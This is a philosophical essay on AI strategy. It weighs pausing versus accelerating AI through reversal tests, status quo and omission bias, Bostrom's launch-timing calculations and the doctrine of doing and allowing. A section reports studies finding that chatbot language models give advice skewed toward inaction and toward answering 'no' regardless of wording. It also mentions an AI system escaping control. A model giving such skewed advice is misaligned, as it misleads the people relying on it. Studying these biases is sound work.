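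Suppose instead that an earthquake destroys chip factories, governments subsidise AI research to maintain today's pace, and the factories are later rebuilt. Anyone who would then keep the subsidies has a reason to support speeding AI up now. Someone who would keep both the limits in the first story and the subsidies in this one would have to believe that today's pace is worse than both a slower and a faster one. That is possible, but it is more likely that she keeps whatever policy is already in place.

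### Clarke's objections

In *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, Clarke (2016) argues that Bostrom and Ord need to modify their description of the reversal test and clarify the burden of proof it imposes. He also argues that opponents of a change can meet this burden in a way Bostrom and Ord overlooked, and that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than they thought.

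He is right that we should be careful about where we place the burden of proof. A person may be unable to explain why the present pace of AI is best and still be right that changing it would make things worse. Failing the reversal test is evidence about how she formed her opinion, so a planner still has to estimate the effects of the treaty. Bostrom and Ord mostly respect this distinction, since they say that failure gives us reason to suspect bias and allow that many people will be able to answer the challenge.

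Clarke also questions how Bostrom and Ord treat unforeseen effects. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, early relatives of humans, debating whether to raise their intelligence to the modern level. The tribe could not have foreseen literature, music or science, so Bostrom and Ord count the unknown consequences of enhancement as a strong reason for it. Clarke grants that the enhanced tribe would probably live longer, but he sees no good reason to think it would be happier, because available evidence suggests that people in pre-industrial cultures are at least as happy as people in industrial ones. The same doubt applies to the assumption that the unknown effects of superintelligence, or of a treaty against it, will mostly be good.

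The test's limited range matters most for AI strategy. The test works best on a single quantity that can move slightly up or down. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge in a footnote that it is less conclusive for very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain an optimum than a narrow one. A global ban is a very large change, and a treaty would also alter several things at once, including who leads the race and how much of the work is secret or military. Two policies that slow AI equally could therefore have very different results.

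The result of the test also depends on which quantity one chooses. Leaving the race alone seems to preserve the status quo if the quantity is the pace of AI progress, but if it is the ability of the best AI systems, leaving the race alone changes the status quo very quickly and only a ban would preserve it. A planner could therefore choose the quantity that gives the result she wants.

The Double Reversal Test has been used much less. Clarke noted in 2016 that no philosopher seemed to have applied it in a published article or book. Both tests concern only consequences, so they don't address the view that causing harm is worse than allowing it, or Jacob Nebel's defence of a conservative attachment to what already has value. The tests work well against a person who opposes every change to the pace of AI and can't say why, but they are much less useful for choosing between particular AI policies.

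### Russian roulette or risky surgery

Status quo risk can support building superintelligence as well as slowing it down. Bostrom (2026) thinks AI development is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease than like Russian roulette. Some writers make the roulette comparison, in which anyone who declines to play is safe. A patient with severe heart disease might die on the operating table, but she will probably die within months if she refuses surgery. She could wait for a more skilful surgeon, but she might die in the meantime. The disease stands for ageing, illness and other ordinary causes of death, from which superintelligence might rescue people who are alive now.

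The 97% threshold in his simplest calculation, which compares launching immediately with never launching, depends on two estimates of how much longer people would live. Without superintelligence, the estimate is 40 years, roughly global life expectancy at birth minus the median age. After a successful launch, it is 1,400 years, based on a death rate of about 0.07% a year (1 ÷ 0.0007 ≈ 1,400). If superintelligence added only 20 years, launching would require (1 − x) × 60 > 40, where x is the risk of killing everyone, and the highest acceptable risk would fall to one third. If life also became twice as good, the limit would rise to two thirds.

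The threshold changes much more when waiting is possible. Let *m₀* be the yearly death rate before launch, 1/40, and *m₁* the rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400. Let *r* be the rate at which safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe. Rearranging Bostrom's solution for the best launch date shows that it is worth waiting as long as

risk of catastrophe > (*m₀* − *m₁*) ÷ (*m₀* + *r*).

If safety research cuts the risk by a fifth each year, *r* is about 0.22, and the right-hand side is about 10%. With a starting risk of 20%, people alive today would do best to wait a little over three years. If safety research cuts the risk by only 1% a year, waiting helps so little that they should accept a risk of about 69%.

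So leaving the AI race alone can be wrong even if only people now alive count. If competition led a company to launch when the risk was 20% and falling quickly, the launch would be too early by this calculation. A planner who opposes slowing AI because of the harm to existing people therefore needs an estimate of how fast AI is becoming safer, as well as the number of people who die each year.

Bostrom counts only existing people and leaves out more exotic subjects, such as the moral status of digital minds. He also points out that nobody can simply choose a launch date, and that his models alone don't imply any particular policy. If pressed for practical advice, he would move quickly towards human-level AI and then consider a short pause before deploying it widely, because researchers could make unusually fast progress on safety once they had the actual system to study.

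Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. It could come too early and make people unwilling to pause again when it mattered. AI development could move to less scrupulous countries or to the military. Computing power could accumulate during the pause and make progress more sudden afterwards. Governments might never end the pause, or might build an oppressive apparatus to enforce it. Bostrom calls such failures quite plausible but gives no probabilities for them, so the list does not show that a pause would do more harm than good. A planner who wants to compare a treaty fairly with the race will have to estimate those probabilities.

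### Whose consent the race needs

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Häggström says he thinks Bostrom's paper is dangerous. He objects that it leaves out future generations, although Bostrom's earlier work did much to persuade people that those generations matter enormously. He also objects that it measures benefits in years and quality of life rather than by what people want, which for many includes what happens after their own deaths. He guesses that an average person would find it outrageous to accept even a 1% risk of being killed by AI in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. He offers no survey, but the guess is reasonable, and it casts doubt on whether the calculation reflects what existing people want.

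Häggström also accuses Bostrom of a motte-and-bailey, advancing a bold claim and retreating to a modest one under attack. Bostrom can answer that he states the limits of his argument in the paper's title and introduction. He has also told readers online that he would not endorse the person-affecting perspective as the whole truth, and that it may be one component of a better view. But he does not qualify his comparison with surgery in this way, and a policymaker who remembers only that comparison will remember the bold claim.

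The surgery comparison also leaves out consent. A surgeon asks the patient before operating, but nobody has asked the world's population about superintelligence. Häggström says that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a blanket prohibition, which even he finds a bit much. He proposes that developers should have the consent of a solid majority.

His remark shows how much the effect of a unanimity rule depends on what happens when there is no agreement. If building superintelligence requires everyone's agreement, nobody will build it, but if stopping the race requires the agreement of every moral view, the race will continue. A supporter of the robustness requirement who leaves the race alone has chosen the second rule and needs a reason to prefer it to the first.

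Häggström's majority rule also sets a default, which is that nobody may build superintelligence until a majority agrees. Some people will die while they wait for a vote, and they may not have consented to the delay. He could reply that they would die of natural causes, not because of anything the developers did. That reply relies on the distinction between causing harm and allowing it, as does the planner who exempts the race.

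### Delay or acceleration as the default

Critics who agree that the race should have no exemption still disagree about whether to slow AI down or speed it up, and each side can accuse the other of bias. Hofmann (2020), in *Progress bias versus status quo bias in the ethics of emerging science*, describes both biases and observes that optimism and pessimism about technology both rest on little evidence.

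An opponent of delaying AI argues on the Effective Altruism Forum that an asteroid large enough to end civilisation would destroy all future value, but AI systems that replaced humanity might build a civilisation of their own. If those systems had conscious lives or preferences that mattered morally, much of the value of the future could survive. He argues that nobody knows whether such a civilisation would be better or worse than a human one, so people who think impartially about the long run have no reason to treat delay as the default.

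Other members replied that AI systems would probably not care about what humans value, and that many people prefer humanity to survive for reasons unrelated to impartial welfare. One member argued that if we know so little about what AI systems will value, we should wait until we know more. This is a good reason for some delay, because a later decision could use what researchers learn in the meantime. It does not justify an indefinite delay, since researchers may learn most about advanced systems by building and testing them.

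The opponent of delay would rather decide by the interests of people now alive. He supposes that a ten-year pause would cut the risk of extinction from 2% to 1%. About 68 million people would die in each of those years, or 680 million in total, which is 8.3% of the world's population. If AI medicine would have saved them all, the pause would harm existing people far more than it helped them. Each year of delay would have to reduce the risk of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points to offset that year's deaths.

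A member who disagreed with him accepted that a reduction of less than one point a year would not justify a pause for someone who gave no weight to future lives, but expected the reduction to be notably larger. So on this narrow question they disagree mainly about a forecast. The break-even point also depends heavily on the medical assumption. If AI would have saved only a tenth of the people who died during the pause, a yearly reduction of less than 0.1 points would be enough.

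Someone who gives great weight to future generations will accept a year of delay for a much smaller reduction in risk than someone who holds the existing-people view. Under the robustness requirement, the two views can block each other's proposals, as in the four-view example, and whichever option is the baseline survives. Delay can cause irreversible losses, since some pauses might never end and people will die during them. This weakens the case for making delay the baseline on the grounds that governments can end a pause but nobody can reverse human extinction.

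## Evidence that people and AI models prefer inaction whatever the outcome

When moral views disagree, a planner who requires robustness will keep the baseline even without any psychological bias. Psychology matters earlier, when someone chooses non-intervention as the baseline and finds it natural that only interventions must pass a test. If people lean toward inaction for no good reason, the fact that this arrangement seems natural is only weak evidence that it is right.

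### Choices with a labelled status quo

In the first controlled experiments on status quo bias, Samuelson and Zeckhauser gave 486 students at Boston University and Harvard a questionnaire about imaginary decisions. Some students saw a neutral version of each question, in which every option was new, while others saw a version in which one option was already in place. One question asked them to divide a national safety budget between safer cars and safer roads. When there were four options, 18% of students who saw the neutral version chose to spend 70% of the money on cars. That division was chosen by 52% of students when it was already in place, and by 16% when a different one was.

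Few options gained as much as this one, but the pattern was common. In 46 of 66 comparisons, an option was most popular as the status quo, less popular in the neutral version and least popular as an alternative to something else. Samuelson and Zeckhauser fitted a line to all the results:

share choosing an option as the status quo ≈ 0.177 + 0.83 × its share in the neutral version.

An option that half of people would choose in a neutral setting is therefore chosen by about 59% when it is the status quo, and one that a tenth would choose is chosen by about 26%. The advantage also grows with the number of alternatives. Among four equally popular options, 38.5% of people choose the status quo and 20.5% choose each of the others. If AI strategy follows the same pattern, a long list of proposals could make a planner more likely to keep the current policy.

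The status quo was only one influence on the students' choices. In another question, they played a water commissioner sharing out water during a drought. When the previous commissioner had given the town 100,000 acre-feet, they gave it 153,000 on average, and when he had given it 300,000, they gave it 200,000. A difference of 200,000 acre-feet in the previous allocation therefore changed their answers by about 50,000.

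The students were unpaid, and the groups answering each version were often small. Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, calculated that the original study had on average only a 57% chance of detecting effects of the size it reported. After registering their plans, they repeated four of its questions with 311 and then 316 American online workers. The answers again showed a status quo bias on the questions about the safety budget, an investment and a choice between college jobs, but not reliably on the question about the colour of a new car.

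Xiao and colleagues used Cohen's *h* to measure the gap between an option's popularity as the status quo and its popularity as an alternative. An *h* of 0.5, such as the gap between 26% and 50%, counts as medium. In the second group, *h* was at least 0.46 for every division of the safety budget, between 0.27 and 0.75 for the jobs, and between 0.16 and 0.47 for the investments.

The effect may have failed to appear with car colours because changing the colour of a car on order costs almost nothing and the buyer knows what she will get. A new job, by contrast, may mean moving house and making new friends. Xiao and colleagues suggest that participants assumed such difficulties when answering the questions, which would make some of their reluctance to change reasonable. This would not explain all of it, because the investment question stated that taxes and fees were insignificant. Like a new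 job, an AI treaty may bring disruption and uncertainty, so a planner's reluctance to sign one isn't by itself a sign of bias.

People also favour what they have when real money is at stake. Costa-Gomes and Gerasimou (2021), in *Status Quo Bias and the Decoy Effect*, offered students at St Andrews a choice between two lottery tickets, each worth £4.50 on average. One was riskier but had a higher top prize. Among students who started with neither ticket, 34% chose the riskier one. Other students were given the riskier ticket and could exchange it, and 61% kept it.

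That comparison is not quite fair, because the students with envelopes could also choose a third ticket, plainly worse than the safer one. Among students who saw all three tickets and owned none, 45% took the riskier one and 54% the safer one. Ownership cut the safer ticket's share to 37%, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.059).

Of the students who had started with the riskier ticket and gave a usable reason, 68% said they wanted the largest possible prize or liked risk, compared with 31% of those who chose between two tickets and 53% of those who chose among three. Only one mentioned the convenience of keeping what she had. So a default may affect which considerations seem important. A planner could give sincere reasons for leaving the AI race alone that would have seemed minor to her if a treaty had already been in force.

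In *Consumer Rationality and the Status Quo*, Hartman, Doane and Woo (1991) studied two groups of California electricity customers, one with much more reliable service than the other. Customers in both groups chose among six combinations of reliability and price, including the one they already had. Bostrom and Ord report that 60.2% of the customers with reliable service chose to keep it, while 5.7% chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. Among the customers with unreliable service, 58.3% chose to keep it, while 5.8% chose the reliable service at its higher price.

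Some of these customers may have adapted to the service they had, for example by buying equipment that needed constant power. Bostrom and Ord accept that bias is hard to prove and that any one study has other possible explanations. They describe another experiment in which researchers randomly gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar, and about 90% declined to swap. The students may have become fond of their gifts, which would not be a mistake. But Bostrom and Ord point out that fondness is a much weaker justification in ethics, where a person is supposed to judge which outcome is better, not which one she has grown to like.

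### Inaction or the status quo

These results could come from a preference for the status quo or for doing nothing. Ritov and Baron separated the two using scenarios in which doing nothing would bring change, and people still preferred to do nothing. People also reacted more strongly to bad outcomes that followed from action than from inaction, whether or not the action had preserved the status quo. They showed no preference for the status quo when both options required action, or in a matching task that required no action. Ritov and Baron concluded that a bias toward inaction causes at least part of what looks like status quo bias.

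This result best fits the complaint about the robustness requirement, because omission bias favours not intervening in the AI race, while status quo bias favours stopping it. But Ritov and Baron used hypothetical cases, and "at least part" is consistent with some true status quo bias.

The preference for inaction also depends on how things turn out. In later experiments, Baron and Ritov varied whether an act or an omission led to the better of two outcomes. People always thought it worse to bring about the worse outcome by acting than by not acting. This difference shrank or reversed for the better outcome. A planner who mostly imagines how a treaty could go wrong may therefore be more drawn to inaction than one who imagines it working, even if they agree on its odds of success.

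Baron and Ritov, in *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality*, review work suggesting that people are sometimes biased toward action rather than omission, and that a preference for whatever is normal can be mistaken for omission bias. The two preferences would be hard to tell apart in AI strategy, because both would favour letting companies keep competing, which is normal, over an enforced halt, which would be extraordinary.

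*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022), a preregistered meta-analysis, pools 49 effects from 21 samples. The average difference between people's responses to acts and omissions was 0.45 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.77. If the responses follow bell curves, this means that a randomly chosen judgment of a harmful act will be harsher than one of a harmful omission about 62% of the time. The confidence interval corresponds to a range of 54% to 71%, where 50% would mean no difference. There was some sign of publication bias, so the true average may be lower.

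The effects were weaker for decisions than for judgments of morality and blame. But the clearest evidence of bias would be decisions that leave people with outcomes they themselves consider worse. Blaming harmful acts more than harmful omissions is less clear evidence, because someone who believes that causing harm is worse than allowing it will think the difference in blame is justified.

### Advice from language models

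Planners who consult an AI model about a policy may get a biased answer. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared language models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. Thirteen were moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow a medically assisted suicide, and nine set self-interest against the good of a group. The models were GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct, as Dolan reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (2025). On the moral dilemmas, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did.

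404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of a person who hates a job that helps many others. On questions like this, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. Language models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it only required carrying on as before.

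Cheung and colleagues found a second bias that makes the first harder to measure. Most of the models tended to answer "no" however the question was worded, so they might advise against quitting a job and also against staying in it. In a study of everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit, rewording a question in this way changed answers by an average of 4.6 percentage points for people and 9.8 to 33.7 points for the four models.

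These habits probably come from the training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot. Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The chatbot version had both biases, but the raw version and a version trained on data from psychology experiments had neither. So the chatbot had not simply picked up a human bias from the text it learned from. Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and Maier told Dolan that these ratings are not enough to detect such problems. He also said the research had not tested whether the advice changes what users decide.

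### The OMIT benchmark

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) directly tests what models do when moral theories conflict. It presents each dilemma in two versions, with the same two possible outcomes but opposite defaults. In one dilemma, a driver has hit a deer and left it suffering on the road, and a friend knows how to kill it humanely. In the action frame, the friend is waiting for instructions, and the model must say whether to have the friend kill the deer. In the omission frame, the friend is about to kill it, and the model must say whether to stop the friend.

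Ending the deer's suffering requires answering "yes" and then "no", while keeping the deer alive requires "no" and then "yes". A model that answers "no" both times lets the deer live in the first case and die in the second, which Lee and colleagues count as omission bias. They count answering "yes" both times as action bias.

To find hard cases, they showed 657 pairs of this kind to GPT-4.1-mini and told it to reason in turn as a utilitarian, a Kantian, a virtue ethicist, a care ethicist and a contractualist. They kept the 218 dilemmas in which at least one of these roles consistently favoured one outcome and at least one other consistently favoured the opposite. They then tested eight other models, which had to answer without giving reasons.

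On the selected dilemmas, the eight models chose inaction in both frames 30% of the time on average, compared with 17% for a random sample of all the dilemmas and 12% for a sample of those left out. Dilemmas that produced more varied answers from the panel also produced more inaction. Selecting the longest dilemmas instead made no reliable difference, and selecting those with the most kinds of harm made only a small difference.

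Individual models varied a great deal, as this selection from Lee and colleagues' results shows:

| Model | Inaction in both frames | Action in both frames | Same outcome in both frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49% | 5% | 46% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 11% | 5% | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18% | 0.5% | 82% |
| Grok 4.3 | 12% | 15% | 73% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |

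Larger models did better than smaller ones from the same family, but a low rate of inaction did not always mean consistency. Gemini-2.0-Flash often intervened in both frames, so the outcome it chose changed between them, as it would for a model that never intervened. A supplementary group of five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3, chose inaction in both frames 17% of the time on average. Most of the eight models in the main test were small or old by late 2026, and none of the thirteen matches the best systems now available, so the 30% figure is probably a poor guide to the advice a planner would get today.

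OMIT also has a flaw that the earlier study helps to expose. In both frames, "no" means inaction. A model that tends to answer "no" would therefore seem to prefer inaction even if it had no such preference, and this tendency might well be strongest in difficult cases. Wording some questions so that "yes" meant inaction would distinguish a tendency to answer "no" from a preference for inaction.

When Lee and colleagues asked the models to think step by step, the average rate of inaction in both frames fell from 30% to 14%, although action in both frames rose from 6% to 14%. Asking the models to state a general moral principle first reduced the rate of inaction to 21%. But the rate rose to 57% when the models gave a tentative answer and then imagined the same case with the default reversed, an exercise close to a reversal test. Lee and colleagues suspect that a model that has already leaned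 toward inaction uses the extra reasoning to justify it. People may respond differently, but a planner who wants a model to check its own advice for bias would do better to ask it both versions of the question separately and compare the answers.

### A rule that needs no biased planner

None of these experiments asked anyone to apply a robustness requirement to AI strategy. But we can work out from OMIT's dilemmas what a planner would do if she followed the requirement strictly, with the five characters as her moral views and non-intervention as her baseline. In each of the 218 dilemmas, at least one character objects to killing the deer, or its equivalent, and at least one objects to preventing it, so she would answer "no" in both frames every time. The inertia assumption alone would make her rate of inaction 100%, nearly twice that of the most biased model, even if she had no preference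 between action and inaction.

A planner who weighed the five views and chose the outcome with the most support would usually pick the same outcome in both frames, even if she had the same moral uncertainty and information as someone who answered "no" both times. The two "no" answers might therefore come from a psychological bias, a rule, or a sincere belief that causing harm is worse than allowing it. Lee and colleagues say that their measure does not imply that either action or inaction is morally better.

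The remedy depends on the cause. Training planners to notice their biases would not change what they must do under the robustness requirement, and they could still score the options with a bias if the requirement were replaced. People are also poor at noticing this bias in themselves. When Samuelson and Zeckhauser explained their results to the students afterwards, most accepted the general pattern but seemed slightly sceptical that it applied to them.

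A planner with both the bias and the robustness requirement is worse off than either alone would suggest. In the foundation example, standards work passed with a score of +1 on every view. Suppose a mild dislike of acting leads the foundation to score every intervention 2 points too low on each view. Standards work now scores −1 on every view and fails. The package of the treaty and medical research also fails, because its score on the existing-people view drops from +1 to −1. Under the robustness requirement, the foundation could then do nothing. If it added up the same biased scores instead, it would still support the treaty, by 77 points to 0.

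## The reply that causing harm is worse than allowing it

Someone may prefer allowing harm to causing it because she believes that causing harm is worse, not because she is biased. A defender of the robustness requirement can use this belief to explain why interventions, but not inaction, have to pass a test.

Philosophers call this belief the doctrine of doing and allowing, which holds that reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons against allowing equal harm. Unruh (2020), in *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, credits Warren Quinn with the name. She adds that the doctrine fits common-sense morality and that most philosophers accept it unless they are consequentialists, who generally judge acts by their outcomes alone.

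### The cases behind the doctrine

One of the best-known examples comes from the philosopher Philippa Foot. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) call it Rescue in *The Paralysis Argument*. You are driving to a beach to save five people from the incoming tide. The only path that will get you there in time is narrow, and someone on it cannot get out of your way. Most people think you must not run her over, even though the five will drown if you stop.

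A case by Frances Kamm, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, comes even closer to a default for inaction. A runaway trolley is heading towards five people, and a bystander can turn it onto a track where it will kill five others. Kamm thinks the bystander clearly must not turn it. The harms are equal, so the doctrine rules out intervening.

James Rachels tried to undermine such judgments with two cases. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and lets him die. Most people struggle to see any moral difference between the two men, and Rachels concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die.

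Quinn replied that the doctrine concerns how much it takes to justify an act, rather than how much blame an unjustified act deserves. The police need less justification than a neighbour does to enter your home without permission. But if the police break in without justification, what they do is at least as bad as a neighbour doing the same. Likewise, killing may take more to justify than letting die, even though Jones, who had no justification, is as bad as Smith.

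Quinn also argued that the distinction should matter because your body would not really be yours if other people were allowed to injure you whenever they stood to gain more than you would lose. Samuel Scheffler argued that it matters because we can hold people to moral requirements only if we treat each person as having special responsibility for what she does.

A defender of the robustness requirement can argue that a strategist who brings about a treaty that ruins people's lives has harmed those people and owes them a justification. If she doesn't intervene and the AI race ends badly, the victims' main complaint is against the companies that raced. She is therefore answerable for the harm caused by her treaty in a way that she is not for the harm caused by the race.

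That is a reasonable belief, but it does not make her innocent if she abstains. Jonathan Bennett pointed out that a person who could have prevented a disaster cannot say "I had nothing to do with it". On Quinn's account too, a planner who lets a disaster happen without good reason may be as much to blame as one who causes it.

### Saunders on the costs of action

William Saunders worked on AI safety at OpenAI for three years and resigned after losing trust in its leadership. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, a set of rules for people involved in the race to build AGI (AI that can do most things a human can), he writes that he fears "more the costs of action, rather than the costs of inaction". He thinks this is the right attitude when a failure would be irreversible.

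The actions he fears are decisions that risk a disaster, such as releasing an AI system that may have become dangerous, and unnecessary races to develop risky technology. His remark is therefore not a defence of leaving the race alone, although it sounds like one out of context. He compares these actions to the first test of an atomic bomb, which some scientists had feared might ignite the atmosphere. He could accept the test because their calculations had all but ruled this out, but he thinks even a one-in-a-thousand chance would probably have been too high.

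Under one of his rules, nobody should impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of net benefit. Independent reviewers should check the evidence, and the benefits should greatly exceed the costs, perhaps by a factor of ten. A company would have to pass this strict test before releasing a dangerous system. The robustness requirement applies instead to attempts to stop the company, and it lets the release go ahead.

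Saunders also wants people to try alternatives before they race. He suggests negotiating with rivals even if success is unlikely, recruiting their scientists, and competing over whose systems are safest. He even considers sabotage, though he would not condone it today and would consider it only if a government did it to a developer who was behaving recklessly. Some of these would be large interventions.

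A treaty could also impose risks on people, for example by delaying medicine or giving governments too much power, so its supporters would have to meet Saunders's standard of evidence too. His principles still apply to a race that is already under way.

### Who does the harm

Building a dangerous AI system is an act, so the doctrine counts against developers before it counts against anyone who tries to stop them. A developer might answer that its rivals would build the same system a few months later. MacAskill and Mogensen consider a similar excuse in a case they call Arms Trader. A brutal dictator wants to buy weapons from you and will use them to murder civilians. If you refuse, he will buy them from a less scrupulous dealer. They think you should still refuse, because selling him the weapons would give you an active part in the killing.

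The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a starker example by Frances Howard-Snyder. An SS officer named Franz tortures someone to death. If he had stayed home with a sore throat, his colleague Hans would have done it in the same way at the same time. Franz still killed the victim, and having a replacement does not make his act less wrong. A developer who accepts the doctrine therefore cannot justify launching a dangerous system merely by pointing out that someone else would have launched it.

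The doctrine also applies to risks, which matters because AI developers, unlike Franz, may turn out to have harmed nobody. MacAskill and Mogensen adopt a method in which a person ranks the possible outcomes by her moral reasons, including reasons against doing harm, and then weights each outcome by its probability. A 10% chance of killing someone counts a tenth as much as certainly killing him. This makes developers answerable for the danger they create even if no harm results, though the method can't be used to estimate how dangerous AI is.

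The case against a funder is less clear. An investor who pays to train a dangerous system is much like the arms dealer, since she knowingly supplies the means. A foundation might instead pay for research on testing AI systems, which companies then use to release products sooner. In *Doing, Allowing, and the State*, Adam Hosein describes a man who accidentally trips a traveller at an airport. She misses her flight and is murdered while waiting for another. She would have lived if he had not tripped her, but he did not kill her. The foundation's role seems closer to his than to the arms dealer's, unless it could easily foresee how companies would use the research.

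Some philosophers doubt that a person does harm at all when the harm comes about through someone else's free choice. MacAskill and Mogensen reply that this is mostly a matter of how we use words, since we readily say that Hitler and Stalin killed millions, although others carried out the killings. A developer could use this doubt as a partial defence if terrorists misused its system. The defence would help little if the system escaped control and killed people, because no other person would have chosen those deaths.

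Staying still can also be a way of doing harm. In Bennett's Earthquake case, an earthquake throws you on top of another person, who will suffocate unless you move. If you lie there, you harm her rather than merely allow her to die. MacAskill and Mogensen add that you would have to move even if lying still would save five other people.

Many governments are in a similar position in the AI race. If a government already supplies developers with subsidies, contracts and cheap electricity, "doing nothing" means continuing to supply them, much as the person in Earthquake continues to press on the victim's chest. The comparison is imperfect, because the race might continue without that government's help. MacAskill and Mogensen also regard Earthquake as an unusual case and are unsure exactly why it counts as killing. Still, the comparison shows that a planner cannot assume that keeping existing policies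 merely allows harm.

Companies may also have to deal with the effects of what they have already done. Suppose a woman poisoned a teapot this morning and can still warn the man who will drink from it this afternoon. Jason Hanna's discussion of this case, summarised in the encyclopedia, suggests that her duty to warn him is stronger than an ordinary duty to rescue but weaker than a duty not to kill. She should warn him rather than save five strangers from drowning, but she may not run over an innocent person on the way. A company that has released a dangerous model and can still withdraw it has a similarly strong duty to do so. Unruh thinks such complicated cases also occur in the real world.

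The doctrine favours inaction most when the planner is a true bystander, such as a charity that has never had anything to do with AI. The charity would only be allowing the harms of the race, while it might do harm by intervening. Even then, the doctrine supports a default only against interventions that harm people. The charity could still publish a warning or pay for safety tests without harming anyone much.

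### Whether a pause kills the people who die waiting

The hardest question for supporters of a treaty is whether they would be causing harm themselves. If AI would produce cures for fatal diseases, some people would die during a pause who would otherwise have lived. Opponents of a pause compare the government to a gunman who prevents a surgeon from operating. Supporters compare the government to a scientist who retires a year before she would have discovered a cure, or to an agency that rejects her grant application, and say that in those cases the disease kills the patients.

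A company that halts its own research is like the retiring scientist, because both withhold only their own help. But a government that bans companies from doing research is more like the gunman, because it blocks help that others want to give.

Philosophers have studied this difference using cases in which someone removes a protection. In one, a firefighter sets up a net under a person who has jumped from a burning building, and the jumper's enemy takes it away. The enemy seems to kill the jumper. In another, a man learns that his accountant is about to donate a tenth of the man's income to save the lives of poor villagers, and he cancels the gift. He seems only to let the villagers die. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jeff McMahan's explanation is that a person who removes a protection merely allows harm only if he provided it himself and it either needs more from him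 or is not yet working.

Governments did not provide the research that a pause would stop, so under McMahan's test they may be doing harm by stopping it. But his cases involve aid that somebody has already arranged, and no one has yet arranged a cure that AI might discover in ten years. In *Killing, Letting Die and Preventing People From Being Saved*, Hanser (1999) proposes a separate category for preventing a rescue. He counts it as doing harm but thinks it is morally on a par with letting die. According to the encyclopedia, he makes an exception when the resources needed for the rescue do not belong to the person who blocks it. AI companies could say that a government imposing a pause is blocking a rescue that depends on their resources.

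These theories therefore give opponents of a pause a serious argument. But they leave out that, with AI, the rescue itself may kill people. In Rescue, suppose a police officer closes the narrow path. The five people on the beach drown, but it would be strange to say that the officer killed them, because she only prevented a rescue that the driver had no right to carry out. If developers would seriously endanger the public in order to find cures, a government that stops them is like this officer, and someone who accepts the doctrine should be reluctant to accuse it of killing.

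Bostrom would object that the person on the path gains nothing from the rescue, while people now alive would share both the risks and the medical benefits of AI. MacAskill and Mogensen discuss a relevant case of Kamm's, in which a town considers buying an ambulance whose onboard AI will run over a pedestrian whenever this is necessary to save a larger number of patients inside. Every resident may be safer with the ambulance, since anyone could become a patient. MacAskill and Mogensen nevertheless think that the town would be wrong to use it, and that believers in the doctrine should not accept an expected gain for everyone as an excuse for killing. Some readers will think that the town should buy the ambulance, particularly if every resident agrees, but nobody has obtained the world's agreement to build superintelligence.

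So whether a pause does harm or only allows it depends partly on how dangerous the research is. The government resembles the gunman if AI is nearly harmless, and the officer who closes the path if AI is very dangerous. This classification can affect the decision. In the earlier example of a ten-year pause, each year of delay had to reduce the risk of extinction by about 0.83 percentage points to make up for that year's deaths. If the government would be killing those people, and killing counts twice as much as letting die, the required reduction rises to about 1.7 points per year.

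### Whether the doctrine applies to governments

Some legal scholars think a government can't use the doctrine that causing harm is worse than allowing it at all. In *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?*, Sunstein and Vermeule (2006) start from a study that found that each execution in the United States prevents about 18 murders. Other researchers had criticized such findings, but Sunstein and Vermeule ask what would follow if this one were correct.

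They compare two packages of policies against murder. Package A includes imprisonment and programmes to stop released prisoners from offending again. Package B adds the death penalty. A government will always have some such package in force, so in their view it always chooses between sets of policies, never between acting and not acting. If it keeps A when B would lead to fewer deaths, they argue, it has chosen the package with more deaths, even if it merely leaves old laws in place.

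A government without an AI treaty likewise has laws about what companies may build, who may buy advanced chips and who must pay when an AI system causes harm. Sunstein and Vermeule say that a court that allows a factory to pollute a homeowner's air gives the factory a right to do so. By the same reasoning, a government that lets companies train dangerous systems gives them a right to endanger the public.

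Sunstein and Vermeule also argue that the usual reasons for the distinction do not apply to officials. A private person would have little freedom left if she had to prevent every harm she could. But an official cannot complain that protecting the public interferes with her liberty, because protecting the public is her job. They imagine an absolute monarch who makes all the laws on murder and punishment. When her subjects kill each other, she claims a private person's freedom not to intervene, which they think is absurd.

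Hosein replies that Sunstein and Vermeule have confused the distinction between acting and not acting with the distinction between doing harm and allowing it. A driver whose car has mounted the pavement must steer away to avoid hitting a pedestrian. If he did nothing and hit the pedestrian, he would still be killing someone. A government acts under both packages, but it kills people only under Package B. It does not kill the victims of murderers whom the death penalty would have deterred, because the murderers chose to kill them.

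He also denies that a government's duty to protect its citizens removes the difference between causing and allowing harm. A bodyguard's job gives him a special duty to stop other people from punching his client, and also a special reason not to punch the client himself. In the same way, a government's responsibilities strengthen both its reasons to help its citizens and its reasons not to harm them. New responsibilities also can't cancel other people's rights. If you accept theatre tickets in return for a promise to stab a stranger, you still have no reason to stab him.

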